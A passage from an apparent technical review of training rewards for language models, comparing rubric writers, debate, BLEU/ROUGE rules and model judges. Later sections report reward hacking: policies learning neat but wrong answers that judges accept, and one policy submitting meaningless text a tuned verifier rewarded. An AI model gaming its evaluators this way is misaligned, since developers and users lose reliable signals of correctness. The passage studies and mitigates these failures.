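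The trained 8-billion-parameter rubric writer was also a good source of rewards. Training with its rewards raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% when a 235-billion-parameter model wrote rubrics from the question alone. Training with Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, lowered the win rate from 38.5% to 35.2%, although Nemotron scored 85.2% on RM-Bench and the rubric writer only 69.8%. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch between benchmark scores and training results with Skywork.

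A further experiment tested whether the rubric writer needs continued training. After both models had trained for one round, the policy trained again with either the existing rubric writer or one updated on the policy's latest answers. The updated rubric writer led to larger gains on all four open-ended benchmarks. Continuing to train the rubric writer on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse.

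WeChat Search, part of a large Chinese messaging app, now uses a model trained with this method to answer tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and gave more positive signals. The company withheld the figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were, and longer visits don't necessarily mean the answers were more helpful.

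### EvoRubrics and the need for an anchor

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) update both models at every training step. The policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its scores for the answers vary
- how different its criteria are from each other
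- how closely it resembles an existing rubric for the question
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the existing rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one

The existing rubrics are HealthBench's, which physicians wrote. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without them. It drops the third part and measures improvement with the new rubric itself. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

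| Training | HealthBench, hard cases | Other medical questions | General conversation (out of 10) | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the method kept most of its gain on HealthBench but left the model worse than before on everything else, a decline that HealthBench scores alone would not have shown. The table suggests that the criteria need guidance from outside the training loop, although Ding and colleagues call the self-supervised gains meaningful. They acknowledge that two models with the same origin may amplify each other's biases.

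The HealthBench gains may also be too high, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, and each experiment ran only once.

When a task has a clear outcome, that outcome can be the anchor. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) applies changing rubrics to AI agents and scores each criterion partly by

violation rate in failed runs − violation rate in successful runs

counting only runs to which the criterion applies. If agents break a rule in 60 of 80 failed runs and 10 of 50 successful ones, the result is 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. Unlike DynamicRubric's separation reward, this score changes sign if someone reverses the criterion.

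### Critiques that improve an answer

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, describe CoNL, which judges a critique by its effect. Several copies of a model, each with a persona such as "skeptical reviewer", go through four rounds:

1. Each copy answers the question.
2. Each copy ranks the answers in pairs and criticises them.
3. Each copy revises its answer after reading the criticism.
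4. Each copy ranks the revised answers.

The Bradley-Terry model turns each set of rankings into a quality score V for every copy's answer. A critic's reward is the total improvement in the answers that it criticised, with any decline counting as zero:

critic's reward = sum of max(0, V after − V before)

Suppose a copy criticises two answers, and one then rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the other falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The critic earns 0.2 for the rise and loses nothing for the fall. Copies also earn rewards for writing answers that rank highly and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking. They earn nothing for the first ranking, because otherwise a copy could mark an answer down at the start to make its later improvement look bigger.

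This is a better test than asking a model whether a critique sounds right, since an empty critique gives the other copy nothing to use. But the same model still decides whether the revised answer is better. If all the copies prefer longer answers, "add more detail" will be scored as good advice. The reward is also imprecise, because every critic of an improved answer gets the same credit, regardless of whose advice helped. Critics also get little reward when all the answers improve equally, because the scores come from comparisons within the group.

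Sui and Hooi report gains of 2.7 to 8.3 percentage points over self-rewarding methods on five benchmarks, and results close to training with correct answers. The final version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses four copies and covers creative writing, health advice, research planning and hard reasoning problems.

### Debate before a judge

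Debate changes what the judge reads without changing the judge. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that each side will point out flaws the judge would have missed.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, then a second after reading the other's opening.

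The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, then kept it fixed. The debaters first learned from transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, then from debates against themselves. At each turn, the training system generated two alternative speeches and played out the rest of the debate from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end.

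The preference label reflects the size of the difference:

P(first speech is better) = σ(7 × (first reward − second reward))

If one speech leads to a confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the label is σ(1.4), or 80%, rather than a plain "better". The debaters got rewards only for convincing the judge, whether or not they were right.

On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher for debates by the fully trained models than for debates by the initial ones. When a single model was trained to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, it became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

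After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the solo speakers quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no such training (a correlation of 0.98). For solo speakers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little:

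| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One speaker defending one answer | 68% |
| A speaker for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both speakers together, without seeing each other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from giving the judge arguments for both answers. The judge was about as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. Having an opponent in training may still matter, since unsupported claims are less convincing next to a speech full of quotations.

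The debaters in this experiment had more information than the judge, but they weren't more capable. A judge can easily weigh a quotation from a story, but might not be able to follow either side of an argument about advanced physics. Arnesen and colleagues note that other studies found less benefit from debate on reasoning tasks, and that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge.

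## Fixed rules and reference answers compared with model verdicts

Even after a debate, a model gives the verdict. People who favour fixed rules prefer to avoid model verdicts where they can, most obviously because models take longer to run. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed a fast version of BLEU at 0.0008 seconds per answer, compared with 0.0393 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0732 seconds for a 27-billion-parameter one. At those speeds, scoring a million answers takes about 13 minutes with BLEU and 20 hours with the larger reward model.

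Fixed rules also stay the same when models change. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to German law exams with a rubric judge, which was GPT-5-mini in an earlier version of the paper and is GPT-5.4-mini in the current one. The old judge gave the 155 answers that people had written with AI help an average of 82.2 points out of 100, and the new judge gave them 65.7. On the 18-point scale for German law exams, that is a drop from 13 to 8. Human graders gave 15 of those answers an average of 64.6, so the new judge is probably more accurate. But anyone who compared the two sets of scores without noticing the change of judge would wrongly conclude that the answers had become much worse.

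A developer can also see exactly why a rule gave a score, whereas a reward model would give a number with no explanation. Chang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer scores 0.18 on BLEU and the other 0.10, and the matching text includes the two language headings and the figure 6.1.

None of this helps if a rule's scores correlate only weakly with people's judgments of the answers. The best evidence on this comes from studies that scored the same answers with both rules and evaluator models.

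### BLEU as a measure of helpfulness

BLEU needs a reference answer, which most open-ended requests lack, so Chang and colleagues had other models write the references. They took 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and counted how often each scorer picked the answer the user had preferred.

| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
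| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The last figure comes from the paper's detailed results (the introduction gives 75.6% for the same model). Each percentage has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so BLEU clearly beats preferring the longer answer and is at most slightly worse than these reward models. However, both reward models date from 2024, and the larger belongs to the family that did worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Chang and colleagues didn't include a prompted judge in this comparison.

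Word matching probably works, even for requests with thousands of acceptable answers, because bad answers are often bad in obvious ways, such as a wrong figure, a missing section or a one-line reply where the user wanted a page. Several strong models will usually agree on those points even if their wording differs. BLEU, which combines word matching with a brevity penalty, agreed with people more often than either part did alone. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave better agreement than either alone, so BLEU seems to measure something that reward models don't.

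The main objection is that the references reflect a strong model's judgement. BLEU is the same rule in every row of the table, but when a tiny model writes the reference, it agrees with people less than the length rule does. In effect, BLEU measures how closely an answer resembles what Claude or another strong model would have written, so it reuses a model's judgement rather than providing an alternative to it. This is still useful because the strong model runs only once per question, its text can then score any number of answers, and neither an answer's position nor a note asking the judge for full marks raises its score.

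A stronger model doesn't always write a better reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and the extra text probably obscured the useful matches. Across reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78).

Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 comparisons by subject and found that BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and coding but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. BLEU scores shared text, and "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" are the same answer with little text in common. It would also give almost full marks to a solution that follows the reference line by line but makes a mistake at the end.

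### Training a model with BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and training made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. For comparison, they trained other copies with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by direct imitation of the reference answers. The table gives average scores on four sets of open-ended requests:

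| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one, and it did slightly better than the reward model on Llama. These runs also weaken the objection about references, because the gains didn't depend on answers written by the newest models. People had written 45% of the reference answers in the pool the prompts came from, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

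The results depended on the choice of prompts. The 5,000 prompts were those on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. In smaller runs on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts each, the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, random ones 40.7, and the easiest ones 33.4, which is lower than the untrained model's average.

A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored all four benchmarks, so even this case for a fixed rule depends on model verdicts. There is little human evidence. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second rater judged the reward-model answer better in 57 pairs, so if more than six of the other 63 were ties, that rater preferred the reward-model answer more often than the BLEU-trained model's. These results are consistent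 with the two models being about equally good, but the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

### ROUGE as a test of truth

Overlap is a riskier measure of truth, because one word can make an answer false. On TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 did much worse than a trained grader. Researchers still use overlap to label answers as true or false when they test hallucination detectors, which are programs that predict whether an answer is false, for example from how uncertain the model was when writing it. They commonly label an answer false if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3.

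*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checks this rule against people. Three people labelled each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to questions from Google searches, with refusals counted as wrong. The researchers compared the majority view with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini, which judged meaning rather than wording. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and agreement:

| | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o mini |
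|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | 3 | 3 |
| Right answers rejected (of 130) | 100 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The two scorers caught equally many wrong answers, but ROUGE also rejected most of the right ones. Only 40% of its rejections were correct, compared with 74% of the judge's. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision, which contradicts the paper's own figures.)

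The sample exaggerates the difference because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. A broader test covered all the answers from two models and used the judge's labels as the standard. ROUGE scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 88% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 82.5% for Mistral, compared with 62% and 68% for BLEU. ROUGE is therefore much better at ranking answers than its verdicts at the 0.3 cut-off suggest.

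Most of the problem comes from answer length. Suppose the reference is "1932". The answer "It opened in 1932" scores 0.40 on ROUGE-L and passes, but "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" scores 0.25 and fails. In one of the paper's tests, every answer longer than 100 tokens scored below the cut-off, whether or not it was true.

Bad labels make detectors look better than they are. If ROUGE marks long answers as false, a detector that only responds to length appears to be finding errors. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity, a detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral's answers with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that figure comes from dividing the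 difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is standard for a drop, gives 31%.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Average answer length, used alone as a detector, had an AUROC of about 0.72 with the judge's labels, not far below that of more elaborate methods.

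All six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers, on average, when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's, but three of the six scored slightly higher on Llama's. The gap between the two sets of scores also shrank when the prompt included five examples of short answers. For one detector on Llama, the drop went from 17% to 4%. Much of ROUGE's failure therefore comes from comparing long answers with short references. A developer can reduce this mismatch by getting the model to answer briefly, but an instruction alone is not enough, since the models often gave long answers even when asked to be brief.

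### Air traffic control

Controllers' radio calls look ideal for a fixed rule, because they are short and follow a standard phrasing. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller on a real flight over San Francisco Bay with 36 exchanges. GPT-5.5 rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5, and an expert rated 180 of those. The table gives rank correlations with the expert's overall rating:

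| Scorer | Single replies | Average for each model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| TF-IDF (overlap that gives rarer words more weight) | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Similarity of meaning, from a small model | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

ROUGE-L ranked the nine models almost as well as GPT-5.5 did, but with so few models the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. BLEU-1 was useless at both levels. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe it as close to an exact-match test because it rose only for replies with the judge's top rating. BLEU had done well in *BLEUBERI* with long answers and several references, but here it had one short reference for each reply, and several replies could be correct.

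The comparison also favours the judge. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings while giving their own, which probably brought their ratings closer to the judge's. And the judge rated only the replies most similar to the real controller's, so the ROUGE-L scores varied less.

One exchange shows why ROUGE-L is unreliable for scoring single replies, even if it ranks models well. A pilot tells the tower that the plane will make a full-stop landing. Gemma 2 replied with an instruction to taxi to the run-up area, as if the plane were already on the ground, and the expert and the judge both gave it the lowest mark for safety. GPT-5.4-mini cleared the plane to land and got full marks from both. The real controller's reply, which ROUGE-L uses as the reference, described other traffic instead. ROUGE-L gives Gemma's reply 0.39, mostly for repeating the callsign, and the correct clearance 0.34.

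Rules can also mislead a developer comparing two versions of one model. When the prompt included a transcript of a different flight, average ROUGE-L rose by 0.016, with gains for eight of the nine models, but the judge's ratings barely changed. The transcript apparently made the models' answers sound more like a controller's without improving the instructions.

### German law exams

German law exams ask for long essays that follow a fixed pattern: state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude. Even experts disagree about them. Nagl and colleagues had three people grade each of 45 essays without knowing who or what had written them, and the highest and lowest grades for an essay differed by 24 points out of 100 on average. They then correlated several overlap measures with the average human grade, and also with a second quantity, the judge's grade minus the human one:

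| Measure | Human grade | Judge's grade minus human grade |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | −0.44 |
| METEOR, another overlap measure | 0.72 | −0.43 |

The negative numbers mean that the judge's grade tends to fall relative to the human grade as overlap rises, not that essays with more overlap are worse. Suppose people give a low-overlap essay 40 points and a high-overlap essay 80, while the judge gives them 45 and 70. Both prefer the high-overlap essay, but the judge's grade is 5 points above the human grade on the low-overlap essay and 10 points below it on the high-overlap one.

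Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge gives less credit than people do for resemblance to the reference, so it doesn't seem to be biased towards reference-like writing. But their result could also arise if the judge simply uses a narrower range of grades than people, as in the example. It would then grade good essays too low and bad ones too high, so anything that goes with a high human grade would correlate negatively with the difference, even if overlap had no effect on the judge's grades.

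In the positive column, GPT-5.4-mini's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ones, only slightly higher than BLEU's 0.70. On the 15 model-written essays, the earlier judge, GPT-5-mini, had a correlation of 0.68, slightly lower than BLEU's 0.70 and well below METEOR's 0.78. Fifteen essays are too few to show that overlap metrics are better, but neither result suggests that a judge ranks essays much more accurately than a rule does.

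Overlap probably works here because good essays share so much text, including statute numbers, definitions and the standard steps. The human graders also marked against the reference solution. On short legal questions in the same benchmark, ROUGE's correlation with the judge was only 0.25, compared with 0.69 on essays for the 15 newly written exam cases. The judge also scores ten separate criteria and decides whether an essay passes, neither of which overlap can do. Its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with the human ones with a kappa of 0.60.

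### Judges that do worse than a rule

In a different legal task, overlap hardly worked, and neither did some judges. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, scored answers to questions about contracts. Their method splits an answer into single claims and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then adds any important claims that are missing. The relevance score is the F1 of two fractions:

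- precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

In one example, an answer about payment terms has two correct claims and one irrelevant one, and leaves out that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67.

The table gives correlations with lawyers' ratings of relevance on a company's own contracts and on part of LegalBench, a public dataset. The three judges used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had no reference answers:

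| Scorer | Company contracts | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.105 | 0.248 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| Ready-made judge of relevance | 0.000 | 0.079 |
| Ready-made judge of faithfulness | 0.053 | −0.130 |
| LeMAJ | 0.370 | 0.354 |

The ready-made judges did worse than BLEU and ROUGE, partly because they gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score. BLEU and ROUGE had the advantage of a reference answer, which lawyers had to write for the company's contracts. LeMAJ did better than both the ready-made judges and the rules without a reference answer, so how a developer uses a model can matter more than the choice between a model and a rule. But its correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation in the lawyers' ratings unexplained.

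### Groundedness and the record of what an agent opened

Overlap is a poor test of groundedness for the same reason it is a poor test of truth. But a short program can answer some questions about groundedness exactly by checking a log. When an AI agent searches files before answering, the log records each search and each document the agent opened.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a bridge's opening date, as given in a company file. The agent guesses "1931" without opening the file, and the date in the file happens to be the same. A groundedness judge that compares the answer with the file will pass it because the file supports it, but a rule that checks the log to see whether the agent opened the file will fail it. Catching the guess matters because the agent's next one may be wrong.

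In one case, two leading models scored an agent's plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on, while a rule applied to the log gave it zero. Similar rules can check that an agent searched before reporting that something doesn't exist, or that it used only documents available at the time to the person it was acting for.

The judges made this mistake mainly because they hadn't seen the log. A judge that reads the log could also notice that the document is missing, but a program does this with less compute and won't overlook an entry in a long log. The rule still requires someone to specify which document an answer needs, and it can't show that the agent reported the document correctly. An agent that opens the file and then writes "1932" passes the log check, but its answer is still ungrounded.

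### Running the rule first

Many rules make mistakes mostly in one direction, so a developer can act on the verdict that is usually right and send the other answers to a judge. ROUGE accepted 33 of the 200 answers from *The Illusion of Progress*, and 30 of those were right. If a developer had kept those acceptances and sent only the other 167 answers to GPT-4o mini, the two together would have accepted between three and six of the 70 wrong answers, compared with three for the judge alone. This would save only about one judge call in six, because ROUGE rejected many good answers. The saving should be much larger with short answers and short references.

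Format checks and log checks work the other way round: a failure is conclusive, but a pass isn't.

| Task | What a rule can settle | What a judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date or number with a short reference | Accept exact matches | Whether other wordings mean the same |
| Required format | Reject answers that break it | Whether the content is any good |
| Open-ended request with good references | Rank systems that differ clearly | Which single answers are good |
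| Answer from supplied documents | Reject if the agent never opened the source | Whether the source supports each claim |

A rule can also check the judge. Some groundedness judges have to quote the passage that supports each sentence, and a text search can confirm that the passage exists. This check needs no other model and would catch invented quotations like those RecurSE's copy produced late in training.

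Keeping scores from a fixed rule such as ROUGE also helps a developer notice when the judge has changed. If judge scores for a fixed set of answers fall by 16 points while ROUGE stays the same, as in the law exams, the cause is probably the judge. If the answers are new and both scores fall, the answers may be worse.

Human labels are most useful where a rule and a judge disagree. In the sample of 200, ROUGE and GPT-4o mini must have disagreed on at least 76 answers, and people sided with the judge on most of them. A developer who reads a few dozen such cases will soon find out whether the rule is too strict or the judge too lenient on that task. The developer still needs a random sample, because the rule and the judge can both accept the same false answer, and a sample of disagreements would never include it.

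## Whether verdicts hold up when models are trained on them

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used answers from models that hadn't been trained on the scorer's verdicts. Such training can raise a judge's false-positive rate even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, and those 10 are the ones with tidy working and a single arithmetic slip. If the policy learns to make only mistakes of that kind, the rate rises from 10% to 100%. Training pushes the policy towards such mistakes because every round favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts, whereas judge drift is accidental.

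### The hidden-anchor audit

Measuring whether verdicts hold up in training requires knowing which answers are right without revealing them to the judge or the policy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a hidden anchor, a reference answer that never appears in a prompt or affects training, and checks whether the policy's final answer matches it exactly.

The questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B trains by self-play in a loop much like the one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. It writes four answers to each of 128 training questions and scores them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, accepting any that get at least 0.5. Each preference pair has one accepted and one rejected answer. The loop runs twice.

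Zhou turned off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning and asked only for a final answer and a trace of the working. This kept accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject. The audit then used 1,319 separate test questions:

| | Before training | After training (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

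Four in five of the model's maths answers were still wrong after training, although it would have looked excellent at maths from the judge's verdicts alone. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter after training than before, so length bias doesn't explain the rise in favourable verdicts. These answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

A control experiment used the same training method but rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy didn't widen, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

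### Where the gap comes from

Let EM be the share of answers that are correct, FPR the false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. In these terms, the earlier formula for an observed pass rate is

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

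The judge was unreliable even before training, when it accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. With 20.9% of answers correct, the expected pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the table. That pass rate already exceeded the share of correct answers by 0.507, so training added less than a third of the final gap of 0.735.

The gap can't exceed 1 − EM, because the false positive rate can't exceed 1. This limit is true by definition, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The paper's real finding is that the gap reached 0.735, close to its maximum of 0.791.

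The formula also shows why a small gap doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. If half the answers are correct and the judge is wrong about 30% of each kind, it still passes half of them, so the gap is zero. A better measure is how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In one of the three runs, this difference fell from 0.313 to 0.059, so by the end the policy earned almost no extra reward for correct answers.

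### Other judges and panels

A developer might hope that a larger model, or one from another company, would catch the errors. Zhou had several judges score the same answers, although only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had taken part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Lead of correct answers over wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 points |
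| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 points |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, which must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 points |

Every judge became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, so the problem wasn't just a quirk of the judge used to train the policy. Llama got worse partly because it accepted fewer correct answers, down from 75.0% before training to 65.0% afterwards.

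The panel accepts an answer only when all three members do, which is the strictest way to combine their verdicts. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65.1% over three runs. If the members had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% in this run. Shared mistakes therefore explain only 8 of the 55 points, and the rest comes from how lenient each judge had become.

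Using the three-judge panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41.2% to 73.3% on a 128-question test. Accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%, so the policy apparently learned mistakes that also convince a judge it wasn't trained to satisfy.

### Making the judge answer first

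Telling the judge to work out the answer itself, and to reject when unsure, helped only a little. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question test. Requiring the judge to write its own final answer before making any comparison, and accepting the policy's answer only if the two matched, cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

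A short argument explains why this should work. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so

FPR ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works alone, so the rate would be at most 7% if the judge worked independently. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so the judge can't have been working independently, even though it was told to recompute. It was probably adopting the answer it was shown.

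The remedy resembles the fixed rules of the previous section, because the judge in effect writes a reference answer and the verdict depends on whether the policy's answer matches it. Zhou also tried hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, then using the result as the training reward. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so a reliable reward wasn't enough to make it better at maths.

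The judge was the same model as the policy, but it could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning turned off, solved about 20%. A company training its strongest model has no judge that much better than the policy.

In an experiment with a weaker judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them to pick the best. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 when it had one program to choose from and by 0.59 when it had 16, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection therefore exploited the judge without any training. Making the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the small one, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong.

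### Limits of the audit

The size of the gap depends heavily on how often the policy is right:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

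Turning off reasoning therefore accounts for much of the headline result. With reasoning on, the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of them after training, so a user who received one would have had little protection.

TruthfulQA is the only test of factual claims here, and it showed no inflation. But the policy was already truthful on 89.3% of the questions, which left little room for any. The result therefore doesn't show that judges of factual answers are safe to train on. Models get far more of SimpleQA's questions wrong, which leaves more room for inflation.

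The result also varies between runs. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy, while in the other two it didn't rise at all. A developer who saw no problem in a single run could have been lucky. Zhou also trained the Gemma model three times with the remedy, and none of those runs showed inflation. One of them used a random seed that had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge either, so only two of the runs test the remedy. The ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the solver in the remedy had 2,048 and could reason at length, which may explain part of the difference.

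The audit and the remedy both need a final answer that a rule can match, so neither works for open-ended answers such as a travel blog post. Zhou leaves these to future work.

### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

A judge should be much harder to fool when it has a reference answer for every question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers, which check maths answers against a reference.

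When the rules accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one harder dataset. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. In training, each such mistake gives the policy the reward for a wrong answer when its answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier and averaged its scores on six maths benchmarks, using the best version from each run:

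| Verifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 |
| Rule, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
| Rule, then the same model tuned to verify answers | 55.6 |

The hybrid gained 2.3 points with about 26% more training time, which supports running the rule first. The last row shows that tuning made the small model a worse verifier in training, even though it improved in ordinary tests. In those tests, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

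After about 450 steps, the reward from the tuned verifier rose sharply, while the reward from GPT-4o, which checked the same answers against the references, fell. The policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The table understates this failure because it uses the best version from the run, before the policy collapsed.

In separate probes, nonsensical or misleading answers fooled most of the model verifiers, including the untuned one that had caused no trouble in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a likely explanation for why the policy exploited only one of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already produced that flaw by how often the judge accepted it.

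One kind of model verifier did hold up, the kind that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The average reward from xVerify, which works this way, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more chances to mislead the judge. The finding that a judge should write its own solution first applies to judges without a reference answer, which need another way to get the right answer. A judge with a reference doesn't have to solve anything, so reasoning adds risk and helps less.

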